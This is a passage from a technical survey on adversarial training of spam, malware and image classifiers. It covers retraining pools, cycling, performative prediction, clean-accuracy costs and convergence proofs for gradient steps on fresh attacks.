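Dropping the original malicious instances breaks the middle inequality when the attacker's response is one of those originals. Whether the defender notices depends on the stopping test. If the test treats the original as already known, retraining stops at $w = -1$ in the example, with a training loss of 0 and a risk of 2. In Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 listing, however, any response not on the list of attacks counts as new, even if it is the original message. The defender would add the original back, retrain and recover the bound. The final sum in their proof for an imperfect oracle includes only the listed attacks, not the originals. So a defender can start without the original malicious data and keep the guarantee, as long as the oracle can add them back.

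When synthetic attacks replace the original data, the training set no longer contains any benign messages. The training loss therefore omits the loss on those messages, which the adversarial risk includes. A filter with a constant offset could score every input at 1, which gives a loss of 0 on every attack and 2 on every benign message. With 100 benign messages and no regulariser, the training loss would be 0 and the adversarial risk 200.

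The case is different when the defender replaces benign examples with attacked versions of themselves, as in Mądry and colleagues' training. If each benign message is replaced by the version of it with the highest loss under the final weights, the loss cannot fall, so the middle inequality still holds. But the filter then protects benign mail against changes that nobody makes in Li and Vorobeychik's model.

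Dropping earlier attacks does not by itself break any of the inequalities. The middle one requires only the attacker's response to the final weights, and a pool without old attacks gives a tighter bound because it has fewer surplus terms. But the defender loses the argument that retraining stops, because that argument depends on a growing pool. In the example, retraining on the latest attack alone never stops. Keeping a record of old attacks only to recognise repeats makes matters worse, because retraining then stops at $w = -1$, where the spammer's response is on record but absent from the training loss.

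Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge in a footnote that the bound no longer holds if the attacks are reweighted. Suppose a defender restores the class balance by giving each of a message's $n$ versions a weight of $1/n$, and the example's pool also contains a second disguise, at $x = 2$. With weights of one third, the lowest pool loss is 2/3, which is reached at $w = 0.5$, among other values. The lowest risk is still 1, and the risk at $w = 0.5$ is 1.5, so the pool loss is not an upper bound on either.

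A defender who knows the weights can restore a valid bound by dividing the pool loss by $q$, provided no malicious version has a weight below $q$. Here $q = 1/3$, so the bound rises from 2/3 to 2. With 20 versions per message the factor is 20, and the bound is probably too loose to be useful. A simpler remedy is to keep the attacks' weights unchanged and give benign messages more weight. This restores the balance and only increases the training loss, so the middle inequality still holds. The footnote rules out reweighting the added attacks, but not the benign messages.

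### The case for replacement

The example can also favour replacement, though it makes replacement seem risky. If the attacker maximises the defender's loss and the defender computes that maximum exactly, the robust loss already accounts for the originals. The attacker may submit the unaltered message, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum, and it counts in full whenever it is the worst version. Minimising the example's robust loss, $1 + |w|$, gives the true optimum of 1, while the pool's minimum of 2 is only an upper bound on that optimum.

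Keeping the original can even lead to a worse filter. If the disguise moves from $-1$ to $-0.5$, full retraining again starts at $w = 1$ and adds the disguise to the pool. The pool loss now has a single minimum, also at $w = 1$, so retraining stops there with a risk of 1.5, while the risk at $w = 0$ is still 1. Training on the original message, which the spammer no longer sends, has kept the filter from the optimum.

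Minimising the robust loss and refitting to the latest attack both train on attacks alone, but refitting treats the attack as fixed, whereas the robust loss includes the attacker's switches between versions as the weight changes. Small steps avoid most of the resulting problem. In the original example, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the current attack moves the weight towards 0 by $\eta$. Once the weight is within $\eta$ of 0, it stays there, and the risk stays at or below $1 + \eta$. The cycle between 1 and −1 therefore comes from combining replacement with complete refitting.

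This argument for replacing the original data does not fully apply to an attacker who weighs evasion against cost, because gradient steps on the current attack then ignore how the attack changes as the model changes, which is the indirect part of the gradient.

### When retraining on current attacks cycles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the cycle also occurs with many features and whole distributions of data. In their model, each feature's averages in the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the features are independent given the class. The attacker may shift each feature by up to a fixed budget. In each round, the attacker shifts all the data as far as possible against the current weights, and the defender refits a linear support vector machine to the shifted data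 alone.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature *non-robust* if the budget is at least as large as the feature's average. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the budget is 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. This swaps which class has the higher average, so the refit gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, and the next refit makes the weight positive again. They prove that no non-robust feature can keep a weight of the same sign for two rounds in a row. With enough such features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never converge.

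The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its average, so that it carries no information on average, and the defender gives it zero weight. A defender who minimises the exact robust loss does the same. The case for replacement therefore holds in a much more general setting than one message with a disguise.

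In one of their experiments, the data had a single robust feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features that were very informative together. Retraining on the latest attacks gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while minimising the exact robust loss gave 70% on both. In another experiment, on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 with five gradient steps per round, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% for retraining and 80% for the exact loss.

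Balcan and colleagues also varied the number of gradient steps between attacks. With one step, the two procedures were about equally robust. Retraining's accuracy under attack dropped by 10% with two steps and by almost 20% with three. This follows from the mathematics of linear classifiers, though they call it surprising. The gradient of the loss on a fixed worst-case attack is the same as the gradient of the exact robust loss, so with one step per attack both procedures make the same updates. From the second step on, the attack is out of date because it was computed for the model before the first step.

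Their theorems assume a complete refit in every round, whereas interleaved training usually takes one step before computing new attacks. The results therefore count more against full retraining without a pool than against the methods that Li and Vorobeychik criticise.

### When it settles

Retraining on current data does settle if the data react gently enough to each change of the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues make this precise in their theory of performative prediction. They call $D(w)$, the distribution of data under a deployed model with weights $w$, *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if

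$$W_1\big(D(w), D(w')\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert w - w'\rVert_2 \qquad\text{for all } w, w'.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one has to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. Two conditions on the loss complete the assumptions. It must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in the weights at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Its gradient must also change by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the weights or the data. If $G(w)$ denotes the weights that a refit to $D(w)$ returns, then

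$$\lVert G(w) - G(w')\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert w - w'\rVert_2 .$$

When $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, every refit brings the weights closer to a single *stable point*, where the weights are optimal for the data they produce. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is one half, ten refits reduce the distance to the stable point by a factor of about a thousand.

An example in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the threshold. The task is to estimate the mean of data under squared loss, but the mean moves to $\mu + \varepsilon w$ once the defender announces the estimate $w$. Here $\gamma = \beta = 1$, and each refit returns the current mean. With $\mu = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the estimates are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, they are 10, 25, 47.5 and so on,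 growing without limit.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, if the loss is $\beta y w$, with $w$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome $y$ equals $\varepsilon w$, each refit moves $w$ to the opposite end of its range. This happens however small $\varepsilon$ is, because the loss is linear in $w$ and so has no curvature. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the same three conditions for repeated retraining.

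The spammer with one disguise violates the sensitivity condition. As $w$ crosses 0, the message jumps from $-1$ to $1$, so an arbitrarily small change in the weight moves the data by 2, and no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the condition. Any single spammer with binary features has the same problem. A large population might still react smoothly if different spammers switched at different weights.

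The condition fits better when people adjust gradually. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants gain in proportion to their score and lose in proportion to the square of the change they make to their features. Their best response is to shift the features they can manipulate by $\varepsilon$ times the classifier's weights. The guarantee is still demanding, since Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put $\gamma/\beta$ at only about 0.01 in this simulation. A defender can raise $\gamma$ by penalising large weights more heavily, but the classifier then fits the data less well.

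### One step at a time, and old data as a brake

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extend the theory to SGD. In their *greedy* variant, the learner takes one gradient step on one example, deploys the new model and discards the example. In the *lazy* variant, the learner takes many steps on fresh examples before updating the deployed model. Neither variant keeps old data, so both correspond to replacement.

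If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, both settle at the stable point. For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to that point falls in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps, as for ordinary SGD, but with $\gamma - \varepsilon\beta$ in place of $\gamma$. Convergence therefore slows as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma/\beta$. Above that threshold, gradient descent can fail for any sequence of step sizes, even when it uses the whole distribution at each step, so small steps do not always stop cycling. They work for the spammer with one disguise because that spammer maximises the defender's loss, which makes every step a descent step on the robust loss.

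In the experiments, greedy deployment did better when the data reacted weakly, and lazy deployment did better when they reacted strongly. Lazy deployment did clearly better in a credit-scoring test with $\varepsilon = 100$, far beyond the proven range. Balcan and colleagues found the opposite, that extra steps between attacks did harm. How often to generate new attacks therefore depends on what the attacker wants.

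Keeping some old data can stabilise retraining without a full pool. Suppose a learner is estimating a mean that moves to $10 - w$ in response to the estimate $w$, so that the data react exactly at the threshold. Starting from 0, retraining on the latest data gives 10, 0, 10, 0 forever. If the learner averages the last two datasets, the estimates run 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.6 and settle at 5. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, using a different measure of sensitivity. They show that the known convergence rates are the best possible for retraining on only the latest data, and that averaging the last two datasets raises the threshold by a factor of $2/\sqrt3$, or about 15%. They call the gain modest, and their proof gives no further improvement for averaging more than two datasets.

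*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies data in which a share $\alpha$ does not react to the model. Retraining then converges if $(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, so if half of the data stay fixed, the other half can react twice as strongly. Benign mail steadies the retraining of a spam filter in this way. A defender could get the same effect by keeping original spam in the training data, but retraining would then converge to weights that suit a mixture of current attacks and messages that nobody sends any more.

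### Stable does not mean optimal

A classifier is optimal if it has the lowest risk once the data have responded. Perdomo and colleagues showed with their biased coin that a stable classifier need not be optimal. They also prove that stable and optimal weights are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable classifier is therefore nearly optimal if the data hardly react.

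With stronger reactions, the stable point can be the worst choice available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves this with a family of problems in which the data sit at the single point $z = \varepsilon w$. One such loss is $-zw + \tfrac12 w^2$, with $w$ between −1 and 1. For fixed $z$, the best weight is $w = z$, so each refit multiplies the weight by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.75$, retraining converges to $w = 0$, as the theorem guarantees. But once the data have responded, the risk is $(\tfrac12 - 0.75)w^2 = -0.25w^2$, which is highest at 0, so every refit increases the risk. Perdomo and colleagues' distance limit also holds here, but it equals 1.5, and no allowed weight is more than 1 away from 0.

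A defender who sees the weights settle therefore still has to measure the filter's risk under attack.

### What replacement costs in clean accuracy

The robust loss does not measure clean accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public leaderboard with that of ordinary classifiers. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

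| Dataset | Changes the attacker may make | Robust models | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each pixel by up to 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Each pixel by up to 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | Each pixel by up to 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These figures measure the drop in accuracy from adversarial training in general, not specifically from replacing the original data. The leaderboard includes methods that keep some clean data in the training loss, and one of its models combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Bunzel also took the accuracies of the ordinary networks from published sources, so the robust and ordinary networks often had different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which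 may hide part of the drop in accuracy.

Experiments that change only the share of clean data show much smaller effects, such as Kurakin and colleagues' drop of 1.3 points on ImageNet. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several sizes. Doubling the sampling weight of clean images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% for a small network and from 94.2% to 94.6% for a larger one. Under the largest attacks, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 44.9% for the small network but fell from 48.3% to 46.6% for the larger one. On this evidence, most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from training on strong attacks at all, and removing the last clean images adds little to it.

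Some of this loss also looks avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified images that a CIFAR-10 network classified correctly but that an attacker could make it misclassify with a tenth of the permitted change. Greatly weakening or removing the attacks on these images during training barely affected robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the remaining images did reduce robustness. This suggests that a defender can choose which examples to replace.

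In theory, a sufficiently flexible classifier should lose little. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best robust classifier with the best ordinary one when the classifier can take any shape. If the attacker can move an input by at most $r$, the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times $\sqrt r$ apart, or at most a constant times $r$ if the ordinary boundary is smooth. By contrast, Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier had to give up 30 points of clean accuracy to become robust.

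Morris and colleagues' result for finite samples requires a very large amount of data, on the order of $r^{-Cd}$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For $r = 0.1$ and only ten dimensions, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The theorem shows that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle, but it gives no reason to expect a small loss from the datasets people actually have.

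Malware detection provides a case closer to Li and Vorobeychik's. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, started with a detector that learns from a large set of older, labelled Windows programs and a small set of recent ones. They attacked it with MalGuise, which rewrites a malicious program's code without changing what the program does, and 13% of the attacks succeeded. Replacing the recent malware in the training data with rewritten versions cut the success rate to 5.1%, and the detector still caught about as much unaltered malware as before. Replacing the older malware as well cut the rate only to 3.2%, while detection of malware fell by 32–44%. An attacker could then do well by leaving the malware undisguised, like the spammer who returns to the original message.

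The result depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker instead used PGD to change the detector's numerical input features directly, the attack succeeded 28.6% of the time if the defender had attacked only the recent data in training, and as little as 3.2% if the defender had attacked the older data too. One difference is that the defender recomputed the PGD attacks for every batch but generated the MalGuise attacks only once, against the undefended detector. The defender therefore never updated the rewritten programs as the detector changed, and with the older originals gone, most of the malware in the training data had been rewritten to evade the undefended detector.

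## What convergence has been proved for gradient steps on fresh attacks?

The rewritten malware in Li, Akil and Bertino's experiment went out of date because the defender generated it only once. Interleaved training avoids this by attacking the current weights at every step. But it then discards the attacks, so it has no pool of them whose loss could bound the risk. Proofs for this kind of training instead use the theory of minimising a function that is itself a maximum.

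### Danskin's theorem and the robust loss

For a single malicious example $x$, write the robust loss as

$$\varphi(w) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} l(w, x'),$$

where $l(w,x')$ is short for $l(f_w(x'), +1)$. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, describes how $\varphi$ changes when the weights move. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, states it for a loss that is differentiable in the weights, with a continuous gradient, and a set $S(x)$ that is closed and bounded. A finite list of permitted messages qualifies. If the weights move from $w$ in the direction $d$, the robust loss changes at the rate

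$$D_d\,\varphi(w) = \max_{x^* \in S^*(w)} \; d \cdot \nabla_w\, l(w, x^*),$$

where $S^*(w)$ contains the worst-case inputs for $w$. If there is only one worst case, then $\varphi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to $\nabla_w l(w,x^*)$. The defender can therefore find the worst attack, treat it as fixed data and take a normal gradient step.

If the loss is also convex in the weights, as the hinge and logistic losses are for a linear filter, the gradient at any worst-case input is useful even when there are several. Let $g = \nabla_w l(w,x^*)$. For any other weights $v$,

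$$\varphi(v) \;\ge\; l(v, x^*) \;\ge\; l(w, x^*) + g\cdot(v-w) \;=\; \varphi(w) + g\cdot(v-w).$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker could also use $x^*$ against $v$, and the second follows from convexity. A vector $g$ with this property is called a *subgradient* of $\varphi$ at $w$. The hinge loss has a kink where the score is exactly 1, but the argument works there too if we use a subgradient of the hinge loss in place of its gradient.

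Convergence follows from a short calculation. If $w^*$ minimises $\varphi$, then a step from $w$ to $w' = w - \eta g$ satisfies

$$\lVert w' - w^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert w - w^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,\big(\varphi(w) - \varphi(w^*)\big) + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

So a small enough step always brings the weights closer to $w^*$. Adding this up over $T$ steps shows that the average weights $\bar w$ satisfy

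$$\varphi(\bar w) - \varphi(w^*) \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$

where $D$ is the initial distance to $w^*$ and $G$ is the largest gradient norm. With the best constant step size, the right-hand side is $DG/\sqrt T$. For the spammer with disguises $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (-2,1)$, training starts at zero and $w^* = (1,3)$, so $D = \sqrt{10}$ and $G = \sqrt 5$. The bound then guarantees a hinge loss of at most 0.1 after 5,000 steps. With many training messages, the same bound holds in expectation if the defender draws a random message at each step. Nothing in the argument requires old attacks or unaltered originals.

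The proof also covers imperfect attacks. If the attack's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, the chain of inequalities, and therefore the final bound, weakens by $\epsilon$. A bad attack can still stop training, because $\epsilon$ may be large. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which the attack gets stuck at $x' = 0$ although the worst input is $x' = 1$. The gradient at $x' = 0$ is zero, so the weights never change. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to their training, because PGD only approximately solves the attacker's problem.

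### When two attacks tie

Mądry and colleagues argued from Danskin's theorem that a small enough gradient step on any worst-case input lowers the robust loss, as long as the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows by counterexample that when several inputs tie for the worst, a step on one of them can raise the robust loss, however small the step is.

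The two disguises are enough to show this. Take the loss $-w\cdot x$ and start at $w = 0$, where both disguises have a loss of 0. The gradient on $a$ is $-a$, so a step of size $s$ leads to $w = (s, 0)$. For every positive $s$, this lowers the loss on $a$ to $-s$ but raises the loss on $b$, and therefore the worst loss, to $2s$. Moving to $w = (0.1, 0.3)$ instead lowers both losses to −0.1.

In the original proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that $\varphi$ increases when the weights move along the gradient $h$ of one worst case, and wrongly inferred that it decreases when they move along $-h$. The inference would be valid if $\varphi$ had a gradient, but at a tie, its rate of change along $-h$ is the maximum of the rates for all the tied inputs, and the rate for one of the others may be positive. In the example, $-h = a$, and the rates are −1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so $\varphi$ increases.

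Cevher illustrates the error with $\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]} w\delta = |w|$. At $w = 0$, every $\delta$ attains the maximum. If the attack is $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, but no descent direction exists because $w = 0$ already minimizes $|w|$. The example of the two disguises is worse for the defender, because the weights there can be improved and the gradient step fails to improve them.

Near-ties cause the same trouble as exact ties at realistic step sizes. If the loss on $b$ is $k$ lower than the loss on $a$, any step on $a$ larger than $k/2$ raises the worst loss. Training also tends to produce ties. At the hinge-loss solution $(1,3)$, both disguises score exactly 1, because nothing favours one over the other.

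In the earlier run of ten updates on these disguises, the worst hinge loss rose three times, from 1 to 3 and then twice from 1 to 2, before it reached zero. The first of those updates still reduced the squared distance to $(1,3)$ from 10 to 9. The error therefore does not affect the convergence proof for linear filters, which needs only a subgradient. But it removes the justification that Mądry and colleagues gave for neural networks, where the loss is not convex and no subgradient argument replaces that justification.

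Latorre and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *Danskin's Descent Direction*, which finds several worst-case inputs and uses them to compute a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. For the two disguises, the steepest such direction is $(0.1, 0.3)$, the shortest vector on the line segment between $a$ and $b$. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) considers a version of the idea for text classifiers.

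Latorre and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling a network's internal values. With batch normalisation and the more usual ReLU activations, PGD training still performed better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, a co-author, remarks in his lectures that the missing descent does not seem to matter in practice. The theoretical error is clear, but there is little evidence that correcting it makes ordinary networks more robust.

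### Attackers who count the cost

Danskin's theorem requires the attacker to maximise the same loss that the defender minimises. Its conclusion can fail for an attacker who weighs evasion against cost, even if that attacker always has a single best response.

Suppose a filter scores a malicious input $x$ as $wx$, and the unaltered input is $x = 1$. The attacker gains in proportion to how far the score falls, like the loan applicants in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, but incurs a penalty of $\tfrac12(x'-1)^2$ for changing the input to $x'$. The attacker's best choice is then $x' = 1 - w$, which gives a score of $w(1-w)$. This score is highest at $w = 0.5$, where it is 0.25 and the hinge loss is 0.75.

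A gradient step on the fresh attack treats $x'$ as fixed and increases $w$ whenever $x'$ is positive. At $w = 0.75$ the attacked input is 0.25, so the step increases $w$. But the true derivative of the attacked score is $1 - 2w = -0.5$, so the score falls and the loss rises. Small steps keep increasing $w$ until $w = 1$, where the attacked input is 0 and the hinge loss is 1. The filter would have the same loss if it ignored the feature by setting $w = 0$. The point $w = 1$ is therefore stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense but not optimal.

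The step omits the indirect part of the gradient. That part is zero when the attacker maximises the loss, but not when the attacker stops changing the input once the penalty for doing so exceeds the gain.

Danskin's theorem does apply to the attacker's own objective, and it shows that the gradient steps in the example maximise the attacked score *plus* the attacker's cost. This sum is $w - \tfrac12 w^2$, which peaks at $w = 1$. The steps in effect reward the defender for raising the attacker's cost, even when the costlier attack lowers the score.

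With binary features, the attacker's response changes only in jumps. Between jumps, the indirect part of the gradient is zero, so the gradient step is correct. At a jump, the adversarial risk can rise suddenly without any sign of it in the gradient. Li and Vorobeychik's model of a cost-conscious spammer uses binary features, so none of the convergence results for the robust loss transfers to their adversarial risk in general.

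*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* proposes a formulation with a similar mismatch for classifiers with several classes. The attacker looks for the input on which a wrong class outscores the right one by the most, while the defender minimises a different, smooth loss at that input. Danskin's theorem no longer covers the defender's steps, but the method works at least as well as PGD training in the results that Cevher reports for CIFAR-10. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy at the end of training was 45.4% with this method and 39.9% with PGD training. Under a stronger attack, the figures were 44.1% and 42.6%.

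### Linear classifiers with a margin

Charles and colleagues proved the most complete results for gradient steps on fresh attacks. They assume the data have margin $\gamma$ and inputs of norm at most 1, and they let the attacker move each input, malicious or benign, by a Euclidean distance of at most $\alpha < \gamma$. The goal is a classifier with margin at least $\alpha$ on the original data, because no permitted attack succeeds against such a classifier.

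Their lower bound shows that refitting can take exponentially many rounds with just two examples, at $\gamma v$ and $-\gamma v$. In each round, the defender chooses a classifier whose weights are almost perpendicular to $v$, so it separates the two points only narrowly. The attack shifts the points by $\alpha$ against those weights. If the next classifier tilts in a direction nearly perpendicular to the last tilt, the shift hardly changes its scores, and that classifier also makes no errors on the pool. Only $d-1$ tilts can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular tilts grows exponentially with $d$, and the defender can use each one once.

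In this example, a trainer that maximizes the margin chooses $v$ in the first round. This gives a margin of $\gamma$, and no attack succeeds. By symmetry, full retraining with the hinge loss and a squared penalty on the weights does the same. The lower bound is therefore not evidence that RAD needs exponentially many rounds.

Charles and colleagues then replace the refit with a single gradient step. Their stochastic version, *α-SGD*, is interleaved training with exact attacks and one random example per step. For a loss of the form $f(-y\,w\cdot x)$ with $f$ increasing, the worst attack moves the input directly against the weights, and the robust loss is

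$$l_{\text{rob}}(w, x, y) = f\big(-y\,w\cdot x + \alpha\lVert w\rVert\big).$$

For logistic loss, this is the only worst attack unless $w = 0$, so ties disappear after training leaves the origin.

With the perceptron's loss, α-SGD becomes an *adversarial perceptron*. Whenever the attacked example is on the wrong side of the boundary or exactly on it, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + y x - \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

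The earlier perceptron bound for attacked data guarantees that training stops after at most $(1+\alpha)^2/(\gamma-\alpha)^2$ updates, with a margin of at least $\alpha$. For $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is 7 updates if the attacker can move inputs by 0.1, and 196 if the attacker can move them by 0.4. The argument also works if only malicious inputs move, as in spam filtering.

Their main theorems concern logistic regression. Standard theory for convex functions with kinks gives a convergence rate of $1/\sqrt t$, but Charles and colleagues obtain roughly $1/t$. They use the fact that the robust loss is smooth everywhere except at the origin, and that the first step moves the weights safely away from it. For full-batch gradient descent, which attacks every example before each step, starting at zero with a first step of size 1,

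$$L_{\text{rob}}(w_t) \;\le\; \frac1t + \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\eta_j}\left(\frac14 + \frac{\ln^2 t}{(\gamma-\alpha)^2}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{rob}}$ is an average over the $n$ training examples, without a regulariser, and later steps may be no larger than $1/\big(\tfrac{2\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha} + (1+\alpha)^2\big)$. For α-SGD with a constant step size $\eta \le \min\{1, 2/(1+\alpha)^2\}$, the average weights $\hat w_t$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

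$$L_{\text{rob}}(\hat w_t) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\eta t}\left(3 + \frac{2\ln t}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)\left(\ln\frac1\delta + \frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha} + \frac{2\ln t}{(\gamma-\alpha)^2}\right).$$

Once the average robust loss is at most $\ln 2/n$, the margin is at least $\alpha$, because a single example that an attack could flip would push the average above that value. This takes a number of steps polynomial in $n$ and $1/(\gamma-\alpha)$. For α-SGD, the formula in the paper contains the inverse cube of $\gamma - \alpha$, but the next sentence gives the inverse square.

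These bounds are polynomial but large. With 1,000 examples, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first requires about 3.5 million full-batch steps, or 3.5 billion attacked examples. The second requires about 290 million single-example steps for 95% confidence. The adversarial perceptron would need at most 7 updates and 8 passes over the same data. The perceptron's task is easier because it only has to reach the margin, while the other bounds also guarantee a very small logistic loss.

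This result is directly relevant to Li and Vorobeychik's objection to interleaved training. α-SGD keeps no pool and trains only on attacked inputs, but on separable data its robust loss provably approaches zero, the lowest possible value. RAD has no such guarantee, though it applies to a much broader setting than the α-SGD result, which requires a linear classifier, exact attacks and an attacker who maximises the loss.

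#### Is training without attacks slower?

Charles and colleagues contrast their results with ordinary gradient descent, which eventually finds the largest margin but can take exponentially long. Their example has one data point at $(1,0)$, starting weights $(0,c)$ and step size 1. They state that the margin stays below $\alpha$ for the first $\exp(c/(1-\alpha))$ steps, which is too strong. For $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives 7.4 steps, but the margin is already 0.66 after two. A step in the proof replaces $\alpha c/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ with the larger quantity $c/(1-\alpha)$, which reverses the inequality.

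Without that step, the proof shows that gradient descent needs at least $\exp\!\big(\alpha c/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\big) - 1$ steps, which is still about 900 million for $c = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. The delay comes entirely from the bad starting weights. From $w = 0$, where the theorems for adversarial training start, one ordinary step would find the best classifier for this one point.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) gives stronger evidence that training without attacks is slow. It studies a network with two ReLU neurons and only two training points, at −1 and 1. For almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, gradient descent approaches the largest margin, but the gap to that margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

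A standard random initialisation sets the network's biases to zero, which puts the boundary exactly in the middle. Training then moves the boundary away from the middle and brings it back extremely slowly. In more than 10% of successful runs, the weights would have to grow to a size of about 100 for the margin to come within 0.01 of the best. Since they grow like $\ln t$, this would take more than $10^{40}$ steps. In Charles and colleagues' linear setting, adversarial training avoids this delay because the loss stays high until the margin exceeds $\alpha$, but nobody has shown the same for this network.

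#### Experiments

Charles and colleagues tested logistic regression on two small datasets. The first had 50 points from each of two circles, plus two points that fixed the largest possible margin at 1. The second contained two species from the Iris flower dataset that a linear classifier can separate with a margin of about 1.22. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training against attacks of size 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and tuned the step size separately for each.

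Both adversarial methods quickly reached a margin of $\alpha$ and then improved more slowly. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generally took much longer to reach that margin. Training on attacks also reduced the ordinary training loss faster than training on that loss directly. On the Iris data, the margin fluctuated more under α-SGD than under the full-batch version, as expected, because each step uses a single example and may reduce the margin on others. The experiments fit the theory and suggest that the bounds on the number of steps are much higher than necessary, but the data are easy and separable by design.

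### Constant steps and large steps

Two papers from 2026 examine how gradient steps on attacks depend on the step size, and both find that training without attacks behaves better.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses streaming SGD, where the learner computes the exact worst attack on each new example, takes one step and discards the example. For data from Gaussian distributions, Sabelli derives equations for the predictable curve that the adversarial risk follows as the number of dimensions grows.

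In *adversarial least squares*, the learner predicts a number and the attacker tries to increase the squared error. As a consequence, no constant step size guarantees that the weights keep getting closer to the minimiser, although a small enough one does in ordinary least squares without noise.

An attack can make a gradient step overshoot a minimum it would otherwise approach steadily, as a one-dimensional example shows. The learner predicts $y = x$ with $wx$, where $x$ is 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Without an attack, the gradient is $w - 1$, which shrinks to zero as $w$ approaches 1, so a step of size 0.1 always removes a tenth of the remaining distance. If the attacker can shift $x$ by 0.5, the best weight is still 1, but the error there is 0.5 instead of zero. At $w = 0.99$ the attacked error is 0.505 and the gradient is about −0.25, so with the same step size the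 weight overshoots to 1.015, farther from the minimum than before.

The weights in this example keep moving around 1, at a distance that depends on the step size. A defender can respond by shrinking the step size over time or by averaging the weights, which Charles and colleagues' bound for α-SGD already requires. When constant-step training does settle in the high-dimensional model, Sabelli describes the limit as the solution of an ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, where the strength of the penalty depends on the training dynamics.

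Sabelli also compares two idealised rules for changing the step size. At each step, one brings the weights as close as possible to the minimiser, and the other lowers the risk as much as possible. The second can be worse in the long run, particularly when the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study full-batch gradient descent for logistic regression. They let the attacker shift every feature by up to $c$, as in the usual image attacks, and assume the data remain separable under attack. They prove that with any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin on the attacked data. Earlier work required steps exponentially small in the number of features.

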